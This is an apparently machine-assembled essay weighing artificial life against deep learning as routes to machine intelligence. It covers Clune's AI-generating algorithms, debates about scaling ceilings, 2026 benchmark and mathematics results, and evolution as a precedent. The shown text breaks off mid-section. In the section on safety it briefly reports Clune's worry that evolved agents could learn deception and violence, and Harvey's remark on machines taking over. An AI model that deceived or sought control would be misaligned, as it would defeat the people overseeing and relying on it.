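# Artificial life as a route to new kinds of machine intelligence, compared with deep learning

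## Two ways to make an intelligent machine, and the claim that one is better

Artificial life, or ALife, is the study of life and evolution by building systems that behave in lifelike ways. Most of these systems are small simulated worlds in which programs copy themselves, change, compete for resources and die. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting numbers inside the network to reduce a measured error or increase a measured reward. Most well-known AI systems of the past decade, from image recognisers to chatbots, use deep learning. ALife has stayed a small field, with its own journal and a yearly conference.

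Some ALife researchers have long held that their approach could produce a kind of machine intelligence that deep learning will not reach, or will not reach first. The claim rests on several beliefs about the limits of neural networks, what evolution did on Earth, and what it could do inside a computer. A reader can accept some of these beliefs and reject others, but judging them requires some understanding of how each kind of system works.

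### Training a network

A neural network consists of simple nodes joined by links. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one node affects another. A node multiplies each incoming signal by its link's weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its output. Channon (1996), in *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at the University of Sussex, gives a common choice of function, 1/(1 + e^−(x − t)), where x is the total input and t is the node's threshold. The output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x passes t. The nodes form layers, from an input layer to an output layer. Networks of the 1950s and 1960s had a single layer in between, according to Aventine's *Artificial Intelligence / Timeline*, while deep networks have many.

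Training also needs data and an objective. The data might be correctly labeled photographs. A large language model (LLM), which is a very large network trained mainly on text, learns from passages in which it has to predict what comes next. The objective is an explicit score that training is meant to improve. In both cases, it measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones.

The usual method is gradient descent, which computes how each weight affects the error and changes every weight slightly to reduce it. Take a network with a single weight w, whose output is w times the input. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1. The output is then 2 and the squared error, (2w − 6)², is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 4(2w − 6), or −16, so raising w slightly will lower the error. Moving w against the slope by a twentieth of the slope's size gives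 w = 1.8 and an error of 5.76. A second step gives w = 2.28 and an error of about 2.07. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero. Large networks have billions of weights, and a procedure called backpropagation computes all the slopes efficiently, starting with the weights nearest the output and passing the errors back layer by layer. Gradient descent needs a score, such as the error here, because the slopes are computed from it.

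When the results are good enough, the developers stop training. They usually freeze the weights before releasing the network, so answering questions doesn't change them. Further learning requires another round of training.

### Growing a population

To build an ALife simulation, a programmer lays out a space, adds a resource such as food or processor time, and puts in programs that each carry a genome, a heritable description of themselves. The genome can take almost any form. In Tierra and Avida, two well-known systems from the early 1990s, it is computer code that copies itself into other memory; in other systems it describes how to wire a neural network. Acting uses up the resource. Programs that gather enough of it reproduce, with occasional copying errors, or mutations, and those that run out die. In the purest version, an ecological simulation, there is no objective, and selection happens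 only because designs that reproduce faster than they die become common.

Sannier and Goodman published a small experiment in 1987, retold by Channon, that shows what this approach can produce. Their creatures lived on a flat grid whose edges wrapped around, with food in only two patches, or farms. Each creature gained strength by eating, lost some at every time step, and gave some of its own to each offspring as starting strength. It could reproduce if its strength was above one threshold and died if it fell below a second, lower one. Its genome held rules for moving in any of eight directions, depending on whether the neighbouring squares contained food. The farms had opposite seasons, and a farm yielded less if the creatures had overgrazed or neglected it in the previous period.

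Two ways of life appeared. "Farmers" stayed on one farm, and their numbers rose and fell with its seasons, while "nomads" circled the world, visiting each farm during its summer. The experimenters then took members of each group from the mixed population and ran each group separately. The farmers managed well on their own, but the nomads needed the farmers because farms declined when nobody tended them between visits.

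Channon saw this as a system outperforming its specification, and in a modest sense it did, since nobody had written either way of life into the program. But the experimenters had chosen the moves, the thresholds and the seasons, and the result was two ways of finding food. People who build ecological simulations don't have to specify which organisms will succeed, but they still have to specify the world those organisms live in.

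An evolutionary algorithm differs from artificial life, though people often confuse the two. It is a search method in which the programmer writes a test, such as the walking speed of a simulated robot. The algorithm scores a population of random candidates, discards the worst, breeds from the rest by copying and mutating them (often splicing the genomes of two parents), and repeats. John Holland developed the basis of the classic version, the genetic algorithm, in the early 1960s. Evolutionary algorithms take heredity and mutation from biology but select candidates by test score instead of survival. Channon devotes much of the thesis to arguing for dropping the test, because nobody can say exactly what intelligence is and so nobody can write a test that would select for it.

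A designer chooses how the system changes, by gradients or by mutation and selection, and separately chooses whether a score steers the change. Neuroevolution, which alters a neural network's weights or wiring by mutation and selection, usually uses a score but not gradients. So an argument against objectives applies to most evolutionary algorithms as much as to deep learning. And praise for neural networks isn't an argument against ALife, because the creatures in a simulated world can have neural networks for brains, as Channon's did.

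### A shared ancestry

The American computer scientist Christopher Langton named artificial life in 1986 and organised its first conference in 1987, at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The work itself began earlier. A short history written for The Gradient in 2019 by Lana Sinapayen, an artificial life researcher at Sony Computer Science Laboratories, goes back to John von Neumann. Before biologists knew the structure of DNA, von Neumann used pencil and paper to work out how a pattern on a grid could build a copy of itself from stored instructions. In the early 1950s the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli was running evolutionary algorithms on military-grade computers.

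Neural networks come from the same years and largely the same circles. *Wetware network-based AI* begins its history of "network cybernetics" with the idealised model of nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Communications of the ACM, cyberneticians at the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953 debated how brains relate to computers and whether machines could learn from their surroundings. The Open University's *Conclusion* contrasts the cyberneticians' interest in feedback, purposeful activity and a body in its environment with symbolic AI's concern with rules, representations and abstract thought.

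Inman Harvey, who supervised Channon's thesis at Sussex, bases a history of AI on this divide. Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, sorts a century of technical work into two broad camps. One is inspired by computation, and he names it after "good old-fashioned AI". He calls the other cybernetic, or ALife-inspired, and credits it with making the advances in deep learning possible. The label "ALife-inspired" is generous to his own field, since neural networks are some four decades older than the term ALife, but the kinship is plausible. Sinapayen adds that Harvey's ideas influenced Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, though she gives no details. In Harvey's history, ALife and deep learning are branches of one tradition, and their researchers disagree about which of its ideas will lead to the most progress.

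Early arguments for artificial life did not compare it with deep learning. In *Artificial Evolution*, Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997) asked whether evolution offered AI a new path, and gave the example of a mobile robot whose control network and visual sensors they had evolved together. A year earlier, Channon had argued that researchers must either understand intelligence well enough to program it or build a device that outperforms the specifications they give it. He thought programming would produce useful software but could not fully achieve machine intelligence, and he called evolutionary emergence "the foremost hope" for the second approach.

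Deep learning has since produced devices that fit that description. Nobody programmed an LLM's abilities line by line. So even if Channon's argument against hand-programming was sound, anyone who claims today that evolving a machine is better than training one needs a further reason.

### "Already dead"

Olaf Witkowski, chief scientist at Cross Labs, a research centre in Japan, said in an interview with HackerNoon that deep learning was "already dead". He took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo, and PhilPeople's *Olaf Witkowski* lists him as vice president of the International Society for Artificial Life and a co-organiser of its 2018 conference in Tokyo, "Beyond AI". The interview is undated but took place after the conference, which he speaks of as past.

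He went on to describe a shortage of ideas, though the phrase sounds like a judgment on the technology. Neural networks, he said, go back to the 1960s. More computing power, convolution (a way of wiring networks for images) and other tricks had since improved them, and people were now busy applying the result. Asked whether there was a ceiling, he answered that the field was on a plateau and would stay there until someone found radically different principles of learning. Tuning the current method left researchers less time to look for another. ALife researchers had been looking for decades, which made ALife "the natural next step", though in his view not the only one.

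He still expected the field of AI to keep growing. He said that backpropagation is quick, that another paradigm would take time, and that for now researchers could improve what they had with "tweaks". He named attention as one of these, a mechanism that lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. Today's LLMs are built around attention, though the interview does not mention LLMs. He also conceded that ALife is long-term research that solves practical problems only as a side effect of understanding nature better. The interview records how deep learning looked to a well-placed sceptic at the time, and later evidence is needed to judge whether the plateau existed.

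Around the start of 2018, Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning* that the method would need to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence. He quoted the Google researcher François Chollet, who thought that vision and speech had already entered a period of diminishing returns. New Savanna's *Is deep learning on the way out?* (2019) reported that a different technique had dominated AI in each decade, and that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos expected the pattern to continue in the 2020s. Sinapayen saw the first signs of an "AI winter", a collapse of confidence and funding, and argued that there could be no AI without artificial life first. The winter did not come, and neural networks still dominated AI in the 2020s, which counts against the forecasts but leaves open whether evolution could do something that training cannot.

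### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, made the most careful version of the case. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) compares two routes to general AI, by which he roughly meant AI at least as smart as humans. On what he called the manual path, researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then work out how to fit them together. He listed more than fifty candidate blocks, including attention, planning and theory of mind, and called the list very incomplete. He worried more about fitting the blocks together, because they interact in ways that are hard to predict. The most ambitious attempts so far had combined about six to thirteen of them, and a full assembly might need something like an Apollo programme, which academic science rarely organises.

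The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, a process that learns all of this by itself from a simple start. It has three pillars:

1. Learning the architecture. An automatic search, instead of a person, decides how a network's parts connect. By 2019 such searches had already found designs that beat human ones on standard image-recognition benchmarks.
2. Learning the learning algorithm. A slow outer loop adjusts a learner over many tasks, so that the learner becomes quick at picking up new ones. Clune's model is evolution, which over a very long time made brains that learn within a lifetime.
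3. Generating the environments. The system invents its own training problems, in a useful order, neither too easy nor too hard for the current learners.

Clune thought that generating environments was the hardest pillar and the least explored. He pointed out that programs that play against themselves face ever tougher opponents but their environment never changes, and that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive a car or write poetry.

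Clune gave several reasons for expecting this route to succeed first. The main one was that in AI, learned solutions have tended to replace hand-made ones once there was enough data and computing power. For years researchers designed by hand the visual features that image-recognition programs relied on, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook those programs. Clune expected the same to happen to the design of learning systems themselves. Computing power was also growing exponentially, and an AI-GA could readily use as much as it got. Small teams could start at once, without waiting for many separate parts to be combined. Finally, evolution had already produced intelligence on Earth, which he took as proof that the general idea can work.

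He expressed "high uncertainty" about which path would win and expected the manual one to produce the more useful systems in the near to middle term. His main concern was the amount of computing AI-GAs needed. He wrote that his confidence in them would rise greatly if vastly more computing became available overnight, but for the time being the manual path got more out of each unit. He therefore argued only that even a 1 to 5 per cent chance of AI-GAs coming first would justify a matching share of research money, which was far more than they were getting.

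Clune opposed design by hand, not deep learning. He assumed that neural networks would play a large part, and the outer loop in his scheme can itself use gradients. He asked readers not to call AI-GAs an "evolutionary approach", partly because evolution is only one of the methods that could drive them and partly because many machine-learning researchers had dismissed evolution.

Developments since 2019 do not fit neatly into Clune's division between the manual path and AI-GAs. People chose the architecture and training method of LLMs, and human writers produced most of the training text, so LLMs are not the product of an AI-GA. But they were not built by combining fifty modules either, as the manual path would have it. Clune had allowed for a surprise of this sort. He would count it in favour of his own side if a few simple principles turned out to be enough and the system learned the rest.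 That is reasonable, but it makes the accuracy of his forecast hard to judge.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Witkowski nor Clune makes the whole case. Put together from what they and their colleagues have said, and filled in where they are silent, it runs like this:

1. Deep learning has a limit that more scale (more data, larger networks, more computing) will not remove.
2. Evolution made general intelligence once, and can do so again in a computer at a cost that someone could pay.
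3. Evolution in software can be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new and increasingly complex forms without settling down.
4. What it produces would differ from trained networks in ways worth having.
5. Deep learning will not reach the same gains first, or absorb them.

Witkowski argues for the limit, but Clune's case does not depend on it. Clune argues from the precedent of natural evolution. That argument rests mostly on its claim about the resources required, since few people doubt that evolution produced brains. Open-endedness is ALife's great ambition. Witkowski describes it as a mechanism that can create novelty by itself forever. If no simulation can do that, any simulated world will eventually stop producing anything new, however promising its start. Clune also gives the fullest statement of the value of being different. He expected AI-GAs to produce a far wider range of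 minds than human designers could imagine, including some alien to us.

The fifth premise, which advocates seldom state, is that deep learning could not adopt the useful parts of artificial life. If evolution in software produced something valuable, such as a way to invent new training problems, a laboratory with a large trained model could add that part and keep everything else it had. Artificial life would then have contributed a good idea without being the better way to make an intelligent machine.

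All five must hold for the strong conclusion that ALife will produce a better intelligence than deep learning. Someone who gave each an independent 70% chance would put the chance of all five at about one in six. They are not quite independent, since a hard limit on deep learning would also make it less likely to succeed before ALife does. Still, the strong conclusion requires much more than Clune's milder conclusion about research funding, and a reader can consistently reject the first and accept the second.

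### What "better" could mean

"Better" has at least four meanings in this debate, and Clune gives a different answer for each in his paper.

It can mean faster: general intelligence arrives at an earlier date. Here Clune leaned towards AI-GAs, with the doubts already described.

"Better" can mean needing less computing, energy or money for the same ability, and Clune gave the manual path the advantage on that measure. He expected the outer process to be enormously wasteful, but he also expected the learner it produced to master a new problem from a handful of examples, as people can. Any comparison of efficiency should therefore separate the resources needed to produce a learner from those needed to teach it.

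A third meaning of "better" is "more novel", which is the closest to ALife's aims, as its catchphrase "life as it could be" suggests. A system that arrived late and was very expensive could still be worth having if it thought in ways that no network trained on human data does. But a novel system isn't necessarily a capable one. The farmers and the nomads, for example, were new but could only find food.

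The last meaning of "better" is "safer", in the sense of easier to understand, predict and correct. Clune judged his own proposal the more dangerous of the two. He reasoned that an AI-GA is a runaway process by design, that its makers would know less about the result than if they had built it piece by piece, and that competition in a simulated world might reward deception and violence. But he allowed that ordinary neural networks are already so hard to interpret that the difference in transparency might not matter much. In his history, Harvey argues that AI so far has consisted of tools with no motivations of their own, and that the robots "could not care less" about taking over. That description would be a poor fit for creatures that exist only because their ancestors survived and reproduced.

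## Has deep learning reached a ceiling?

Witkowski's plateau is one version of the first premise, that deep learning has a limit. But people who talk about a ceiling mean at least four different things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

| Ceiling | The claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Performance stops rising as developers add data, computing and network size | Several laboratories spend more, and their models stop improving | Models keep improving as spending grows |
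| Data | Networks need far more experience than an animal does to learn the same thing | The gap stays wide on tasks that are new to both | A network picks up an unfamiliar skill with about as much practice as a person |
| Continual learning | A model cannot go on learning once its training ends | Models in use for months get no better at their work, or lose old skills as they gain new ones | A model improves steadily on the job without its developers retraining it |
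| Originality | Models recombine what people have written and never originate anything | Specialists can trace every apparently new result to known ideas | Models produce ideas that specialists judge new and then build on |

Only part of the scale claim can be tested. Good results can show that deep learning has not reached a ceiling yet, but no number of them can rule out reaching one later.

### Performance and scale

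In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an LLM learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers then refine the model, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

To see whether pretraining has stalled, researchers measure how well each new model predicts text that was not in its training data. For each token in the text, they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. The average over all tokens is the loss, or log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable.

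Companies rarely publish perplexity figures for their models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released them for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Raschka considered this the first real confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining still works. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, then responded with the company's own curve, which also falls, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

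OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, so the figures describe one kind of prediction. The two companies' curves also can't be compared with each other, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) gave another, more mundane explanation for the sudden drop, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep slope shows one company catching up and should not be extrapolated. The flat stretch before 2026 would also be weaker evidence of a ceiling, since it would reflect that company's difficulties rather than a limit of the method.

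Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This matters for the argument about artificial life. A prediction that pretraining alone would stop producing gains might have been right about those years, but reinforcement learning is also deep learning, since it adjusts a network's weights to raise a measured reward.

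Tests of what models can do also suggest that deep learning has not reached a ceiling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

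A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise each year. An analysis from earlier in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already estimated growth at about that rate, compared with roughly threefold per year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Growth had not slowed by November, but the prediction also covers 2027.

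The doubling time of these horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would more than double or halve the horizons. The horizons have also been hard to forecast. In January 2026 METR's Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). November's 27 hours is close to her January guess, but METR had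 changed the tasks in between, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Scores on two other tests rose even more steeply. One is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of small interactive environments that the player has to work out by acting in them. When it launched in March, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup that the testers had adapted to OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, which is the fairer comparison with the March scores.

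The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. About a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which still leaves most of the projects below a professional's standard.

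### Where the gains are thinner

Sceptics can reasonably reply that progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had focused on those subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically. Epoch found no speed-up on another test, WeirdML V2, though it had little earlier data for comparison.

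According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's own November tests included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch, a research institute. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

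Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave lengths 33 times those that OpenAI reported for its own research work and 41 times those that Google reported. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

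These are serious objections to treating a benchmark as a measure of useful work, but they do not show that deep learning has reached a ceiling. Naam describes capabilities as still growing, though more slowly than forecast, and scores on the Remote Labor Index, which covers ordinary commercial work, have also risen sharply.

More direct evidence about diminishing returns exists, but most of it is secret. METR spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*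 (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that finding.

The speed-up may also be a one-time jump in the rate of progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Neither company had sped up twice. Perhaps each was benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning, one a year later than the other. If so, the faster pace will last only as long as that method keeps producing gains, and then somebody will have to find another. That is a reasonable worry, but so far the field has found the next method each time.

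### Can a model originate anything?

Some critics would accept all the figures so far but still say that LLMs only rearrange what people have already thought. Yuan Cao, who used to work at DeepMind and now runs Unreasonable Labs, compares an LLM to a very dense net whose mesh gets finer with more data but always has holes. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports Cao's argument that a trained model's architecture and weights are fixed, so it can recombine the information it has stored but cannot form a truly new concept.

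Mathematics is a good test of whether deep learning has reached a ceiling, because a proof either works or fails and specialists know what their colleagues have already tried. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, after posing about 4,000 to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. For 42%, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen, which is normal in research mathematics. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing.

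A larger result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

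A sceptic could explain such a run by saying that the models search well, without crediting them with ideas. A general statement is disproved by a single case where it fails, and a computer can sometimes find such a counterexample by trying enough candidates. This explanation would be strong if counterexamples made up most of the AI results, but they don't. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21% (78 of 372).

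Most of the results are therefore general proofs, but the evidence on how new their methods are is mixed. One paper in the release dealt with the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the primes. The zeros still in question all lie in a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip; the model excluded them from a quarter of it. Yet when Leech and colleagues assessed the paper's originality, they quoted the verdict "nothing much", with a question mark. The proof contains a new sieve, a tool for picking out numbers such as primes, but the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined getting without the full Riemann hypothesis.

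Another paper addressed a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which is about whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The version for fractions stayed open because nobody could find the right sort of formula to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. The model's proof doesn't need that formula.

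In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called those solutions "deeply creative". This is recombination in the most literal sense, since the trick was Sauer's. But he began by repeating a common saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. Most mathematicians would also fail a test of originality that the model fails for reusing Sauer's trick.

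In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, published in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued that experts had examined that summer's mathematical breakthroughs and found them less novel than they looked. That may be a fair criticism of the summer's results, but it is hard to extend to the autumn, when the models settled problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

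A deeper objection is that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal argued this in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), while accepting that AI can now solve major problems. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a similar line from Bill Thurston, that mathematics produces clarity and theorems "by themselves" are not the product. This argument is about the purpose of proofs and doesn't bear on whether the ideas in them are new. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson wrote of the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers and had no doubt that mathematicians who understood those ideas could use them to do new things.

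The objection does, however, point to something the October release never tested, because people chose all 4,000 problems. Much of original work, in mathematics and elsewhere, is asking a question that nobody had thought to ask. The nearest thing to a test of that in 2026 is METR's request for new evaluations, which produced nothing its staff could use. Choosing the question is also where artificial life may have the most to offer. Clune's hardest pillar was a system that invents its own problems, and the attraction of open-ended evolution is that nobody sets the task. The claim that models cannot originate anything is no longer tenable, but there is some support for the narrower claim that they are poor at finding problems worth solving.

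### Learning from little, and learning for good

The case against deep learning is stronger when it concerns how networks learn. Transformer's article gives the example of its author, who had to log 50 hours of supervised driving before taking a driving test in Florida. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, plus billions in simulation, and can still drive in circles for no clear reason. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the system has needed over a hundred thousand times as much real driving.

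That figure makes the human look like a faster learner than is fair, because a learner driver starts with some sixteen years of seeing and moving and a brain already shaped by evolution. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist quoted in the same article, doubts that people are better at learning in general. He suggests they may just be better at learning what matters in the human world. People's inborn sense for faces and social situations doesn't help them predict how a protein will fold.

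As with Clune's AI-GAs, producing a learner has different requirements from teaching one. Producing an LLM takes more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. But an LLM that solves an ARC-AGI-3 environment has worked out unfamiliar rules by acting in it, as a person would. Within a year, models went from solving almost none of these environments to solving most of them. So on small, self-contained tasks, the gap between models and people in how much teaching they need seems to be closing. The gap remains enormous for physical skills such as driving, where the data ceiling is still a fair description of the state of the art.

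Continual learning is a separate problem. A released model's weights are frozen. It can still use what it reads during a session, and developers can let it keep notes for the next one, but it does not change as a person does after a year in a job. If training continues, new lessons tend to overwrite old ones, a failure that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Steen Rasmussen, a physicist who attended the first artificial life workshop in 1987, said in the 2023 *Scientific American* article "Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create 'Artificial Life' Evolve, Too?" that people can build "monstrous deep-learning systems", but that at some point the systems "can't learn anymore".

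None of the results from 2026 addresses Rasmussen's point. Even METR's longest tasks would take a person only a few working days, so they can't show whether a model would get better at a job over a year. Companies instead train better successors, sometimes every few months, and the existing models don't change.

In artificial life, by contrast, an ecological simulation has no point at which learning stops and use begins. Its population keeps changing for as long as the program runs, but change is not the same as learning. Rasmussen asked what a system needs in order to keep learning, answered "Nobody knows," and did not say that his own field had the answer.

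### What the sceptics would build instead

Doubts about scaling are common among people who know deep learning well. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its report *Future of AI Research* (2025). About three quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. They answered before most of the results described above, so the figure may have changed.

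Three of the best-known doubters helped to build the field, and Transformer quotes all of them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said before leaving the company that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks it's now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach general AI with some innovation along the way, but he sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

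These claims are more modest than Witkowski's. LeCun criticizes LLMs, which are only one use of deep learning. Sutskever expects the research to need the big computers, and Hassabis gives even odds that no big idea is missing. None of them offers a measurement showing that scaling is running out, and Transformer's own assessment is that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. The researchers' best evidence is the gap between how machines and animals learn. This is real evidence, but it does not show what should fill the gap.

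LeCun proposes a world model, a system that learns how the world works by observing it and can then predict what an action will lead to. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into a more abstract description and predicts at that level, rather than predicting every pixel or word. A robot running one version learned to move objects it had never seen. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning until 2026, is relying on reinforcement learning alone. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess without studying human games and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Cao wants to join an LLM to an explicit, changeable map of concepts, similar to those used in older symbolic AI. When an engineer asked the system from Cao's company for a sheet that was strong, flexible and light, it proposed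 a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer gave an ordinary LLM the same problem and got something similar.

None of the three is proposing artificial life. JEPA and AlphaZero are neural networks trained on an objective, so LeCun and Silver are proposing a different kind of deep learning. Silver comes closest to the ALife researchers because he wants intelligence to come from experience and play instead of human text. But his agents learn from a reward and don't have to survive or reproduce.

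The record up to December 2026 therefore refutes two of the ceilings as people usually state them, because models have kept improving and can produce new ideas. Current systems do need large amounts of data, and their weights are frozen after training. These are real limits, though nobody has shown that they are permanent. An advocate of artificial life can fairly point to both, but would also have to show that evolution is a better remedy than world models and reinforcement learning, which already have working systems and many more people working on them.

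## Natural evolution as a precedent, and the cost of repeating it

The main reason to think that evolution could make an intelligent machine is that it has already made intelligent animals. Clune calls a process that learns as much as possible by itself "the only approach that we are certain can work", because on Earth such a process began with the simplest replicators and produced the human mind. Nothing in that process understood what it was doing. This shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but it leaves open how often evolution succeeds and what resources it needs. Anyone who plans to repeat it on a computer needs to know both.

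Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that people tend to conflate. The first is that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it too, by whatever method suits them. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. This argument is a reason for optimism about AI in general, and it supports deep learning as much as artificial life.

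The other argument is that engineers can get intelligence by running evolution on fast enough computers. Artificial life depends on this argument, which has three premises: evolution produced human intelligence, it did so without extraordinary luck, and computers will soon be able to do as much searching as natural selection did. Nobody in this debate disputes the first premise, but the other two are much less secure.

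### Was Earth lucky?

The fact that evolution produced human intelligence on Earth does not by itself show how likely it was to do so. Any species able to ask the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, whether that happens on most life-bearing planets or only one in 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It affects how much computation a programmer would need to repeat the process. If Earth was the one success among a million similar planets, the programmer would have to simulate about a million Earths to have a good chance of success.

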